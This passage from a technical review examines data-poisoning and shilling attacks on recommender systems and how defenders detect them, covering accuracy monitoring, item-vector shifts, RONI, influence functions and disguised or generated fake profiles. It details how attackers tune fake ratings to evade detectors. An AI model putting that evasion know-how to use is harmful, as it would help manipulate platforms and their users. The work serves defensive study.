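| Zhang and colleagues | Generative, MicroLens videos | 0.5% of histories | HR@10: 6% → 4% | Top-ten rate after the trigger up by 23.2 points |

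Accuracy rose in three of the six cases, so an alarm triggered only by drops would have missed those attacks. The rises are not evidence that poisoning improves a recommender. In the *Spattack* result, the rise amounts to one extra hit among 6,040 users.

In Ning and colleagues' results, the poisoned model was more accurate than the clean one in 17 of 18 set-ups, but the 18 share only three clean models, one per dataset. The MovieLens figures are consistent with a test set of 95 cases, in which the clean model got 37 of its 90 valid answers right and the poisoned one 45 of 95. Chance could easily explain that difference. Accuracy on held-out data also reveals little about a backdoor, because ordinary test cases do not contain the trigger.

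Zhang and colleagues expected their conditional attack to have little effect on overall measures, making it harder to detect. Their accuracy figures exclude histories that end with a trigger, the ones the attack aims to change. A platform's own score would include these histories, but they would be diluted among all the others. On MicroLens, accuracy fell from 6% to 4%, which looks large enough to notice. But it fell only to 5% with twice as much poison, so the drop may be due more to random variation in training than to the attack.

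Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, testing two recommenders on three datasets and averaging five runs. In all six combinations, a version of their attack put the target item in the top ten recommendations for 3% to 5.5% of users and reduced the hit ratio by 0.3% to 3.4% of its value. An attack that paired the target with random items hardly promoted it but reduced the hit ratio by 3.5% to 5.7%, so a defender monitoring accuracy would have had more reason to worry about the ineffective attack.

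Some attacks cause obvious damage. One that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison cut the hit ratio of the recommender CL4SRec on beauty products from 7.56% to 3.72%, but it reduced accuracy by only 1% to 8% in the other five combinations of recommender and dataset. In the *Spattack* tests on data from the games platform Steam, an older attack called A-hum cut the hit ratio from 7.97% to 6.40%, while *Spattack* left it at 7.86%. Attackers can also optimise their profiles to leave overall predictions unchanged.

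### When the attacker wants general damage

An availability attack is easier to detect from the MAE because unaffected ratings don't dilute its effect. If it increases the error on every test rating by 0.02, the MAE also rises by 0.02, which is forty times the rise in the example with one target.

The test set covers only items that people chose to rate, but the availability attack in the 2016 paper targets the unfilled cells of the rating matrix, from which the platform picks its recommendations. Predictions for those cells can get worse without an equal loss of accuracy on held-out ratings, particularly if the test set is mostly ratings of popular films.

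An attacker can also spread the damage over time. If each training run is 1% less accurate than the one before, no drop between consecutive runs looks alarming, but after 20 runs the recommender has lost 18% of its accuracy. Comparing each run with a fixed starting point would reveal the decline. It would also pick up innocent changes, such as a new catalogue or an influx of users with unusual tastes, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish these from an attack.

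### Fake ratings in the test set

Experiments usually check accuracy on test data that contains no fake ratings. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the standard procedure for targeted attacks, which is to add the fake users as new accounts and then measure the results on held-out genuine users. Zhang and colleagues likewise split their data before adding the poison, so their test data stayed clean. A platform doesn't have this advantage because it doesn't know which users are genuine. If it picks test ratings at random, some will be fake.

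Suppose a site has 500,000 genuine ratings and holds out a fifth of them as a test set, on which its recommender has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.75. The target item has 250 genuine ratings, 50 of them in the test set. An attacker adds 250 fake profiles, each with a rating of 5 for the target and 50 filler ratings. A fifth of these ratings go into the test set, adding 50 fake ratings of the target and 2,500 filler ratings.

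The attack increases the error on the target's genuine ratings by one point, to 1.75. But if the poisoned model predicts 4.5 for the fake users, its error on their ratings of the target is only 0.5. The average error on the target is then 1.125, so more than half of the increase has disappeared.

The filler ratings affect the MAE even more because there are so many of them, and whether it rises or falls depends on how the attacker chooses them. If each filler is the film's average rounded to a whole number, and the model predicts that average, the error is typically about 0.25 and the overall MAE falls from 0.75 to about 0.738. If the fillers instead scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 1.1, as in Lam and Riedl's template, their typical error is about 0.88 and the MAE rises to about 0.754. Both changes are much larger than the 0.0005 that the target would cause in a clean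 test set.

Lam and Riedl do not state whether their test sets contained fake ratings, which makes the changes in MAE they report harder to interpret. If the test sets did contain them, some of the rise may have occurred because fake users' ratings were hard to predict, rather than because predictions for genuine users got worse.

A defender could also treat an unexpected improvement as a warning, which would fit the 2016 suggestion to look for "deviations". The defender could instead build the test set from accounts the platform has good reason to trust, or from ratings it collected before the suspected attack. Trusted accounts may not represent other users' tastes, and old ratings cannot cover items added to the catalogue since. New items are attractive targets because they often sell at a premium, as Lam and Riedl point out.

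## Checking accuracy and learned vectors item by item

A targeted attack is hard to see in an overall score because the other items dilute its effect. Scoring each item separately avoids this problem, but the defender then has thousands of scores to watch, many of them based on only a few ratings.

### Prediction error for one item

The mean prediction error of item *j* is the average gap between its ratings and the model's forecasts:

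$$E_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i\left|r_{i,j}-\hat r_{i,j}\right|$$

Here $\hat r_{i,j}$ is the forecast for user *i*, and $n_j$ is the number of ratings in the average.

Yang, Sun and Zhang (2018), in *Evaluating Prediction Error for Anomaly Detection by Exploiting Matrix Factorization*, built a detector based on prediction error. It takes a random subset of user profiles, factorises their rating matrix and uses the result to predict ratings. It then looks for items and users with unusual mean errors, and returns the suspicious ratings and accounts. The defender doesn't have to compare users or design features such as RDMA. Yang and colleagues report that the detector worked well on MovieLens 100K compared with earlier methods. They also ran it on a large set of Amazon ratings and examined the timing and distribution of the flagged items' ratings.

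Random variation limits how small an attack this check can reveal. If the errors on single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, an average over 50 of them typically varies by about 0.08, so a one-point jump stands out. With only two test ratings, the average varies by about 0.42. Among 1,700 such items, the largest chance deviation would be around 1.4 points, so a one-point jump could easily go unnoticed.

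Some films also have large errors without any attack. If half of a film's raters give it a 5, the other half give it a 1 and the model cannot distinguish the two groups, the average error is two points. Comparing a film's error with its own past errors avoids this false alarm, but a new film has no past errors to compare with.

The choice of forecasting model also matters, because training a recommender on fake ratings moves its forecasts toward them. In the toy table of films P to T, the original model forecasts that an account like Ana's will give T a 2, which is three points below the fake rating of 5. After retraining, the forecast is 1.5 points away from both the fake rating and Ben's genuine one. If the attacker enters the same profile nine times, the retrained model forecasts 4.7 for all ten raters and the average error is only 0.54, so a bigger attack can produce a smaller error.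 To avoid this, the defender can score new ratings with the model from before they arrived.

### How new ratings move an item vector

A rating's error doesn't show how much the rating changes the recommendations, because a three-point error has far more effect on a film with two ratings than on one with two thousand. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, by Sulthana Shams and Douglas Leith, therefore measures how far new ratings move an item's learned vector. In their earlier paper, *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023), they worked out how fake ratings change these vectors and suggested monitoring the vectors over time.

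Suppose an item has the vector $v$, and hold the users' vectors still. Matrix factorisation chooses $v$ by least squares, which means that

$$Av=\sum_i u_i r_i,\qquad A=2\lambda_V I+\sum_i u_iu_i^{\top}$$

where $i$ runs over the item's earlier raters and $I$ is the identity matrix. When new users $k$ rate the item, their ratings add similar terms to both sides. Solving for the new vector $v'$ and subtracting the old one gives

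$$v'-v=\Big(A+\sum_k u_ku_k^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_k u_k\,(r_k-u_k\cdot v)$$

The shift depends on three things:

- **The earlier raters**, through $A$. The more people like the new raters have already rated the item, the less the vector moves.
- **The new raters**, through their vectors $u_k$. These determine the direction of the push, and therefore which users' forecasts change.
- **The unexplained rating**, $r_k-u_k\cdot v$. This is the part of the new rating that the old model did not predict. If it is zero, the rating moves nothing.

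In the toy table, T had one earlier rater, so $A$ is 1. The fake account's number is 1 and the unexplained part of its rating is 3. The shift is 3/(1 + 1), or 1.5, which takes T's number from −1 to 0.5 as before.

A second dimension shows why the direction matters. Suppose the first entry of each vector stands for comedy and the second for horror. Comedy fans have the vector (1, 0), horror fans have (0, 1), and a forecast is again 3 plus the product of the two vectors. A film with the vector (1, −1) has ratings from 30 comedy fans and two horror fans. The model forecasts a 4 for the first group and a 2 for the second. An attacker now adds five fake accounts that each give the film a 5, and uses filler items to choose which genuine users those accounts resemble:

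| The fakes resemble | Their vector | Old forecast | Unexplained part | New film vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy fans | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | (1.14, −1) |
| Horror fans | (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | (1, 1.14) |
| Fans of both | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 2.2 | (1.08, 0.65) |

The same five ratings move the vector fifteen times as far when they seem to come from horror fans. The unexplained part is three times as large, and the group has only seven raters, counting the fakes, instead of 35, which multiplies the shift by another five. Genuine horror fans now get a forecast of 4.14 instead of 2.

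In the last row, the fakes like comedy almost as much as horror, but the vector moves almost entirely in the horror direction because 30 comedy ratings constrain its first entry and only two ratings constrain its second.

Ratings that don't change the item's vector don't change the model's forecasts either. If the model already forecasts a 4 from an apparent comedy fan, a fake 4 from that profile would escape this check but would also have no effect. This makes the check harder to evade without weakening the attack than a check on the whole profile. An attacker may still need only a small shift if the target is already near the top of people's lists.

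The formula assumes that the users' vectors do not change. If a platform retrains everything from scratch, the old and new models can have completely different vectors but identical forecasts, because rotating all user and item vectors together leaves every dot product the same. In the toy table, reversing the sign of every number changes no forecast, but every film's vector would seem to have shifted. To avoid this problem, a defender can keep the user vectors fixed and solve only for the item's vector, or compare the forecasts for each group of users instead of the vectors.

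### Disguised fillers and disguised ratings

In 2023, Shams and Leith compared the item-vector check with a prediction-error check and with PCA, which flags the accounts that contribute least to the site's main patterns of taste. They simulated average attacks on MovieLens 100K in which the fake profiles' fillers came only from the more popular films. PCA's detection rate was 1.0 when the fillers came from the top 60% of films, but 0 when they came from the top 20%. Both item-level checks stayed at 1.0.

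Popular fillers disguise the profile as a whole, but not the rating of the target, which still disagrees with the model's forecast.

The attacker can disguise that rating too. When the fakes also gave ratings one step below the maximum, the prediction-error check had a detection rate of 0.51 and the item-vector check 0.86. One likely reason is that absolute errors cannot cancel. If five honest users' ratings each differ from the prediction by one point, some too high and some too low, the average error is one point but the item's vector hardly moves. Fake ratings push the vector in the same direction, so moderate errors add up.

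A lower fake rating weakens the attack. In the toy table, one fake 5 puts T at the top of Ana's list, but one fake 4 only brings T level with S, so the attacker needs a second account to put T ahead.

The item-vector check also produces many false alarms when the attack is disguised. Shams and Leith had to accept a false alarm rate of about 35% to detect these attacks almost perfectly. If ten of every thousand cases are fake, that setting would flag all ten along with about 346 genuine ones, so precision is below 3%. The check could help decide what to examine next, but a platform could not rely on it to delete ratings.

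### How many trusted ratings the check needs

Shams and Leith sort users into groups with similar tastes. Their method works well only once an item has about 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each group, because the check needs a reliable starting point.

The update formula helps explain this number. Suppose $n$ genuine members of a group have rated an item, and $m$ new accounts that resemble them now rate it with an average unexplained part of $e$. With the penalty at zero and groups that lie along separate axes, as in the comedy and horror example, the shift is

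$$\frac{m\,e}{n+m}$$

If the new raters are honest, $e$ is not exactly zero. It varies both because the new ratings vary and because the old forecast came from a limited sample. If individual ratings within the group have a standard deviation of one point, the standard deviation of $e$ is $\sqrt{1/m+1/n}$. The table compares five fake ratings with this honest variation, for a group whose old forecast was 2:

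| Earlier genuine ratings from the group | Shift from five fake 5s | Multiple of honest variation, fake 5s | Multiple of honest variation, fake 4s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.14 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 6.5 | 4.4 |

More genuine ratings make the attack less effective and easier to recognise. Most of the gain in detection comes from the first 25 genuine ratings, since the multiples cannot exceed 6.7 and 4.5 however many ratings there are.

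Many items will not have that many ratings. MovieLens 100K has an average of 59 ratings per film, enough for two or perhaps three groups, and most films have fewer because a few hits collect so many. The items that are easiest for attackers to promote are therefore often ones the check cannot cover. The starting ratings must also be genuine. If an attacker rates a new film before anyone else, the fake ratings become the baseline and the genuine ratings that follow look abnormal.

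The method also failed for attacks smaller than 1%, or about nine accounts on MovieLens 100K. This may be because, by the same formula, a single fake 4 after 25 earlier ratings deviates by only about twice the honest variation, and honest ratings deviate that far about one time in twenty. But the formula uses the number of fake raters, not their share of the site's users. On a site with a million users, a thousand fake ratings of one item would be an attack of only 0.1%, yet they could still move the item's vector far beyond normal variation. The 1% limit may therefore be due more to the size of the test dataset than to the method.

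### Training with and without a batch

Instead of looking at the ratings themselves, a defender can test what they do to the recommender. The steps are simple:

1. Train a model on data that the platform trusts.
2. Train a second model on the same data plus a batch of new data.
3. Compare the two models' errors on a separate set of trusted cases.
4. Discard the batch if it makes the errors clearly worse.

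This approach comes from spam filtering, where Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in 2008 as "reject on negative impact" (RONI). They tested it one email at a time on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. They were defending against dictionary attacks, in which the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. A filter trained on these emails treats those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. The filter became practically useless when 1% of its training messages came from the attacker.

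To test an email, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages, trained the filter with and without the email, and repeated this five times with new samples. They tried 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. The test caught every attack email and flagged no ordinary spam. On average, each attack email caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4.

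The tiny training set matters because one message out of 21 can noticeably change what the filter learns, while one out of 10,000 usually cannot. A recommender's training data is harder to shrink this way, because a sample of 20 users would leave most items with no ratings. A platform would probably have to test accounts in batches, and rejecting a batch of 100 new accounts that contains ten fakes would also reject 90 genuine users.

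Nelson and colleagues found RONI's main weakness themselves. In a focused attack, the spam contains words from a specific message that the attacker wants the filter to block, such as a competitor's bid. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases. RONI could not tell these attack emails from ordinary spam, because the attack affects a future message that is not in the test set.

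Ten years later, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) found the same weakness with other classifiers. The study designed a targeted attack called StingRay, which adds ordinary-looking samples with correct labels. The attacker measures how much each sample would harm overall performance, as RONI does, and keeps only those that do little harm. The study also tested a target-aware version of RONI, which considers only whether a training sample causes the model to misjudge the attacker's target.

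| System under attack | Average number of poison samples | Attacks that RONI fixed | Attacks that the target-aware version fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware detector | 77 | 0% | 15% |
| Predictor of software exploits | 7 | 0% | 40% |
| Predictor of data breaches | 18 | Timed out | 20% |
| Image classifier | 16 | Too costly to run | Too costly to run |

Using the target-aware version requires knowing which case the model got wrong, so it can only help after someone has noticed the attack. On the exploit predictor, it also cut the model's performance to 67% of the clean model's. Even this version misses samples that have little effect individually and cause the error only in combination.

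These tests were harder for RONI than the original ones because Suciu and colleagues used a modified version of the method and assumed the defender had no clean test set. The malware result also covers only 97 of more than 800 successful attacks, since RONI timed out on the rest. But RONI missed the focused attacks on the spam filter even with trusted test data, so the lack of clean data cannot fully explain why it misses attacks.

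Computation is a separate problem, because the number of models to train grows with the number of samples to test. For the image classifier, RONI would have needed more than 50,000 training runs for each threshold, and Suciu and colleagues did not attempt it.

All of these experiments used classifiers, so they don't show how well RONI would work on a recommender. If the defender compares only the overall MAE, averaging will usually hide the effect of a targeted attack. Because both training runs produce predictions for every item, a defender who doesn't know the target can compare the two models item by item and look for any item whose error has jumped. This again requires trusted ratings of the target.

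### Limiting each rater's influence

The closest counterpart to RONI designed for recommenders appeared in 2007, a year before RONI. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, describes an algorithm that scores each rater by the effect of their past ratings. Suppose an account's rating raises the forecast for a user from 3 to 4. The account earns credit if the user later gives the item a 5, because it reduced the error, and loses credit if the user gives it a 2, because it increased the error. The algorithm limits how far the account can move the next forecast, so that the possible damage never exceeds the credit it has earned plus a small starting allowance.

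If each account has an allowance of $c/n$, an attacker who controls up to $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ in total net damage, whatever ratings they enter. The attacker can build up credit by rating honestly, but those ratings must first improve the recommendations by as much as the later ones harm them. The guarantee does not depend on how many of the site's users are honest.

To provide this protection, the system partly ignores honest newcomers until they have a record, so it loses some of the information in their ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each genuine rater is at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$, and that any system with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case. It takes many ratings to distinguish an informed newcomer from someone who guesses at random. Therefore, no useful recommender can resist an attacker with an unlimited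 number of accounts.

The guarantee covers only the immediate change in a predicted rating. A fake rating can also affect how the recommender interprets later ratings, and the algorithm does not count that damage. The algorithm also observes an error only when the user rates the item, so it has little data on items that people see but seldom rate.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions offer a cheaper way to find out what a rating does. They estimate how a forecast would change if one rating had never been in the training data, using only the model that is already trained. For a forecast $g$ and a rating $z$, the estimated change is

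$$\Delta g\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla g^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $n$ is now the number of training ratings. Reading from the right, $\nabla L(z)$ measures how strongly the rating pulls on the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training error, and its inverse converts that pull into a movement of the parameters. Finally, $\nabla g$ converts the movement into a change in the forecast. For a single item with the users held still, this gives almost the same result as the item-vector formula.

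A recommender has so many parameters that even this calculation is slow. In *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2018) found that the basic version could take up to an hour for one forecast on a MovieLens dataset with a million ratings. Matrix factorisation computes a forecast from just two vectors, the user's and the item's, so their faster version considers only the ratings that involve that user or item, usually a few hundred. It took 0.75 to 1.6 seconds per forecast, compared with roughly three to 37 minutes for the basic version in the same tests.

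The estimates were also accurate. For each of 100 forecasts, Cheng and colleagues removed the rating with the largest estimated effect and retrained the model. The estimated and actual changes in the forecasts correlated at 0.98 on MovieLens and 0.99 on Yelp. For a neural recommender, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.93. The test did not cover ratings with smaller effects, which were too small to separate from the randomness of retraining.

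That work was meant to explain recommendations to users, and the experiments did not include fake ratings. In one example, the model predicted that a user would give *The Lion King* a 4.04, and the most influential of the user's own 53 ratings changed that prediction by only 0.036. To find an attack, a defender would probably have to add up the influence of many suspicious ratings on the same item.

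Simple addition becomes inaccurate when the fakes make up a large share of an item's ratings. In the poisoned toy table, T's number is 0.5. The influence estimate predicts that removing the fake rating would lower it to −0.25, but the true value is −1, so the estimate captures only half the change. If T had ten genuine ratings, the estimate would capture about 91%. For a film with 20 genuine and ten fake ratings, all from users with similar tastes, it would capture two-thirds. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) attributes this kind of error to the derivation's assumption that the defender removes only a small part of the data. The ranking of suspicious items may still hold, but the estimates will be least accurate for unpopular items, where a few fakes do the most damage.

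Influence estimates are more established as a way to remove bad data after it has been detected. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function*, used them to remove known bad data from a trained recommender. Their method was over 250 times faster than methods that retrain the model, and its recommendations were similar in quality to those after full retraining. They also found that the ordinary formula is incomplete for recommenders such as LightGCN, which combine information from connected users and items, because it omits how removing one click changes the predictions for the remaining clicks. A detector based on influence would need the same correction.

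Attackers can also use these estimates. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) describes earlier attacks that used influence functions to find the genuine users who most influence the recommendations, or to generate more effective fake profiles. It also lists defensive uses, including removing noisy data and training methods that resist poisoning. An attacker who can estimate the influence of each fake rating could spread the attack over more accounts, so that no single rating has an unusually large effect.

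## Attacks that imitate ordinary users

An attacker who knows which statistics a defender monitors can try to keep them normal, but the attack still has to change some recommendations. A check can detect a disguised attack only if it measures a statistic that the attack disturbs.

### The disguise in the 2016 paper

Li and colleagues tested their attacks on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings by 138,000 users. Their undisguised optimised profiles rate films chosen uniformly at random, which makes them detectable because real users favour popular films. They also tested a disguised version that keeps its ratings close to the average and variance of each film's ratings from real users, which weakens the attack somewhat.

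To see whether a defender would notice the fake accounts, they ran a paired t-test on which films the fake and genuine accounts had rated. The test's p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if both groups choose films in the same way. The undisguised profiles had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference real. The disguised profiles had a p-value of about 0.7, and their attack was only slightly weaker. Both kinds of profile had more effect than profiles with random films and random ratings.

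A p-value of 0.7 means that the test found no clear difference between the two groups, not that they are alike. A test on a small sample can miss a large difference. Suppose 20% of genuine users have rated a popular item, and each fake account rates it with a probability of 25%. A typical p-value is about 0.38 with 50 fake accounts and practically zero with 5,000 that behave the same way.

A t-test also compares only averages, so it can miss large differences that cancel out. Li and colleagues do not state what they paired. If they had paired each film's share of all fake ratings with its share of all genuine ratings, the average difference would always be zero, because both sets of shares add up to 100%. Every attack would then have passed the test, but the undisguised attack failed, so they must have paired something else.

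The fake accounts also imitate each film's ratings separately. Suppose half of all genuine users give films X and Y a 5, and the other half give both a 1. Each film has an average of 3 and a variance of 4. Fake accounts that give each film a 5 or a 1 at random match both figures, but half of them give one film a 5 and the other a 1, which no genuine user does.

Correlations measured across the whole site would hardly reveal fake accounts that match real users' feature averages and variances, even if the fakes' own features are uncorrelated. By the covariance formula for mixed populations, such accounts shrink every correlation in proportion to their share of all accounts. If 1% of accounts are fake, a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.297, a change well within chance variation on a site with 10,000 users.

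A batch of new accounts can reveal much more than a single account. If every pair of 20 films in one genre correlates at 0.3 among genuine users, the sum of each user's 20 standardised ratings has a variance of 20 + 380 × 0.3, or 134, because some people like the whole genre and others dislike it. For fakes that rate each film independently, the variance is only 20. A single fake with a total near zero looks like someone with moderate tastes, but a hundred new accounts with a variance of 20 would be conspicuous, since chance would typically change the estimate by only about 14%. However, the defender has to know which accounts to group together, and few users rate all 20 films.

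The optimisation may also create new correlations, as the 2016 suggestion assumed. Li and colleagues measured neither these nor the missing ones.

The fake accounts may not match even the average ratings of ordinary users. The method produces a rating for every film, on a scale from −2 to 2, then keeps only the few with the largest absolute values, so the remaining ratings are likely to be extreme. Counting the highest and lowest ratings might reveal this, but testing which films the accounts rated cannot.

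### Leaving a light trace

In one test of the paper's "light trace" attack, the attacker tried to lower a film's average predicted rating, which started at 0.8 on the same four-point scale. The average fell to about −0.3 without the restriction on disturbing other predictions, and to about −0.1 with it. The restriction therefore reduced the attack's effect by less than a fifth.

An attack that leaves only a slight trace is presumably harder to detect by monitoring overall accuracy, but the experiment does not show how much harder, because its error measure requires a clean model, which a defender lacks.

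The target film's average predicted rating still moved by 0.9 points, which an item-by-item check could detect if the film had enough genuine ratings for comparison.

### Profiles generated by neural networks

Later attacks are designed to reproduce the relationships between genuine ratings. In *Adversarial Recommendation*, Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates fake profiles while another learns to tell them from genuine ones, and each improves in response to the other.

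They generated 700 fake profiles and computed a matrix of relationships between films for the fake profiles, for genuine users, and for both together. The ten largest eigenvalues were similar in all three matrices. This test is close to the most literal reading of the 2016 suggestion.

But Christakopoulou and Banerjee made this comparison before they adjusted 64 generated profiles to serve an attack. Afterwards, they tracked only how far the distribution of ratings for each film differed between fake and genuine users. The adjustment may have disturbed the relationships between films without affecting this measure.

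Similar eigenvalues also don't guarantee similar correlations. Suppose that among films X, Y and Z, genuine users' ratings of X and Y correlate at 0.5 and all other correlations are zero. If fake users' ratings correlate at 0.5 for X and Z instead, both correlation matrices have eigenvalues of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Eigenvalues measure how strong the patterns are, so a defender also needs to check which films the patterns involve.

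The film-by-film measure has a different weakness. It runs from 0 to 1 for each film, and Christakopoulou and Banerjee averaged it over all 1,682 films in MovieLens 100K. Even a complete change in how the fakes rate one target could therefore raise the average by no more than 0.0006. The average stayed near zero during their attacks, but it would have done so even if the target's ratings had become very unusual.

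The attacks had mixed success. Those meant to lower a film's average forecast among all users who had not rated it lowered the average by a full point for only 6 of 29 films, and did not lower it at all for another 6. Attacks aimed at the one user with the highest forecast worked better. In an attack on *The Joy Luck Club*, forecasts fell by an average of 8 points for the five users with the highest forecasts and rose by about 6 for the five with the lowest. The average drop among all users who had not rated the film was only 0.48.

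Tracking the film's average predicted rating would therefore have revealed a small part of the change, while tracking it separately for fans and non-fans would have revealed nearly all of it. The changes may differ in size in other systems, because a shift of 8 points on a 0-to-5 scale suggests this recommender was unusually unstable.

A more recent attack, DLDA, generates fake user profiles with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic profile remains. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025) tested DLDA with a poisoning ratio of 1% and five target items. On MovieLens-1M, the attack raised one recommender's hit ratio for unpopular targets from 0.04% to 0.83%.

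In separate tests with popular targets, the hit ratio for users' real choices changed by +0.0071 on MovieLens 100K and −0.0038 on MovieLens-1M. Both changes are smaller than one percentage point, whether the figures are percentages of the original score or differences between scores. An alarm set to catch drops in accuracy would not have gone off for the rise and probably not for the fall. The results for popular targets do not include a hit ratio without an attack, so it is unclear how much promotion the attacker gained.

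DLDA also has a training term that spreads the fake profiles apart so that they don't form a cluster. DLDA's fake profiles were nearly twice as spread out as those of AUSH, an attack from 2020. Their centre was also closer to that of genuine users than the centre of another recent attack's profiles was. These averages do not give a detection rate, since two groups can have nearby centres and still be easy to separate.

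Spreading out the fake users did not weaken the attack on MovieLens 100K, where the target's hit ratio was about 2.2% with or without the extra term. On the much sparser Douban data, the attack was strongest without the term, when the fake users were clustered together, but overall accuracy then fell sharply.

DLDA may change how much profiles vary in length. The number of clicks in each fake profile follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean of 50, about 95% of fake profiles would have between 36 and 64 clicks. Genuine profiles usually vary far more in length, so a batch of fake profiles could look too uniform even if no single one stood out.

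Plots can make fake profiles look harder to detect than they are. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) plotted fake profiles from several attacks and found that they often appeared among normal users. The paper attributes this to sparse data, which leaves large gaps where an attacker can place fake profiles. But a plot shows only two or three dimensions, and groups that overlap in those may be far apart in others.

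### Profiles built from real users' ratings

Attackers can preserve correlations without modeling them by copying real users' ratings. AUSH, introduced in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020), takes its filler ratings from a sample of genuine profiles. A neural network generates ratings for a few other items, and the target item gets the highest rating. In the MovieLens 100K tests, 90 of the 94 ratings in each fake profile were copied.

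The paper used almost the same film-by-film distance as Christakopoulou and Banerjee, but without dividing by two, so it runs from 0 to 2. AUSH scored 0.012. The average, random and bandwagon templates scored between 0.054 and 0.058, and two plain GANs scored 0.113 and 0.116. Profiles with no ratings would score about 0.126 on the full dataset, because most users have not rated most films. By this measure, the plain GANs were hardly better than blank profiles, which conflicts with the earlier finding that a GAN's profiles closely resemble genuine ones. The plain GANs also did little to promote their targets.

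Under one matrix factorisation recommender, AUSH put randomly chosen targets in the top ten for 18.5% of users, compared with 17.9% for the average template. Its more realistic profiles therefore did not make the attack less effective in this test.

The copied part of an AUSH profile keeps real combinations of films and real ratings, including the correlations that the 2016 disguise did not account for, but the attack disturbs the link between those ratings and the target. Copying also creates pairs of accounts whose ratings match more often than those of two genuine users would. If two genuine users give the same rating to 40% of the films they share, and each match is independent, the probability that they agree on all of 90 shared films is about one in $10^{36}$. A search for near-duplicates should therefore find the fakes easily, although it would also flag the people they were copied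 from.

DegSim would probably miss copied accounts because it averages an account's correlations with many neighbours. Suppose an account's 20 nearest neighbours each correlate with it at 0.40. Replacing one of them with the account it was copied from, which has a correlation of 1, raises DegSim only to 0.43. A defender who looked only at the closest neighbour would see the correlation jump from 0.40 to 1.

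Attacks that learn from real profiles without copying them do not leave this clue. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) presents Leg-UP, a successor to AUSH that uses real profiles as templates and generates new ratings from them. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) extends Leg-UP to recommenders that use information about users and items beyond ratings, and reports that the fake profiles are still hard to detect.

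An attack that evades a detector in one experiment may be caught by the same detector in another. The AUSH paper used the detector from *Catch the Black Sheep*, which caught most of the template attacks but did worst against AUSH. The paper calls AUSH profiles "virtually undetectable". When Feng and colleagues ran the same detector on MovieLens-1M six years later, it found every AUSH profile in attacks with 20 and 60 fake profiles, and 57% of them in attacks with 100. The datasets and settings were different, so both results can be correct.

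### A filter trained on the attack it faces

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, measured how many fake accounts escaped a filter and how much those accounts still affected recommendations. Their attack targets a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. The filter first flags suspicious accounts using five statistics of their ratings, including RDMA. It then finds items that many of the flagged accounts gave the top rating, and removes the accounts that did so.

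On MovieLens 100K with randomly chosen targets, the average target appeared in the top ten for 0.25% of users without an attack.

| Poisoning ratio | Fakes missed | Genuine users flagged | Target's hit ratio without filter | Target's hit ratio with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38% | 12.7% | 0.34% | 0.30% |
| 1% | 34% | 12.7% | 0.46% | 0.29% |
| 3% | 24% | 12.8% | 1.00% | 0.45% |
| 5% | 23% | 12.9% | 1.51% | 0.67% |

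Huang and colleagues summarise this as almost 30% of the fakes escaping. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, the target's hit ratio after filtering was still 2.7 times its original level. The target reached about six of the site's 943 users, compared with two before the attack and 14 without the filter, so the filter removed two-thirds of the effect. After filtering, the two smallest attacks were no more effective than attacks using simple templates.

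The false alarms may be a bigger problem for a platform than the missed fakes. At 5%, the filter caught 36 of 47 fakes but also flagged about 120 genuine users, so precision was 23%. At 0.5%, it caught about three of five fakes but flagged almost as many genuine users, so precision fell below 3%.

The same experiment included the undisguised attack from the 2016 paper. The filter missed 3% to 6% of the fake accounts and flagged at most 0.5% of genuine users. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, it reduced the target's hit ratio from 0.90% to 0.31%, close to the level without an attack. This is good evidence that a defender can detect the undisguised attack from its ratings, but Huang and colleagues did not test the disguised version. The filter also did not track correlations between items, since all five of its statistics measure how an account's ratings differ from averages or from one another.

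Huang and colleagues also gave the defender an unusual advantage by training a separate classifier for each attack, using 300 fake profiles from that attack and 300 genuine ones. A platform that has never seen an attack has no fake profiles from it to train on, so it might miss even more of the fakes.

In another test, run without the filter, Huang and colleagues dropped the requirement that every fake account rate the target item. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, the attack still raised the target's hit ratio from 0.25% to 0.64%. Fewer of the target's new ratings are then fake, so checking those ratings provides less evidence of an attack. Comparing the recommender's predictions for the item before and after retraining would still reveal a change.

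### "High-concealed" attacks and their detector

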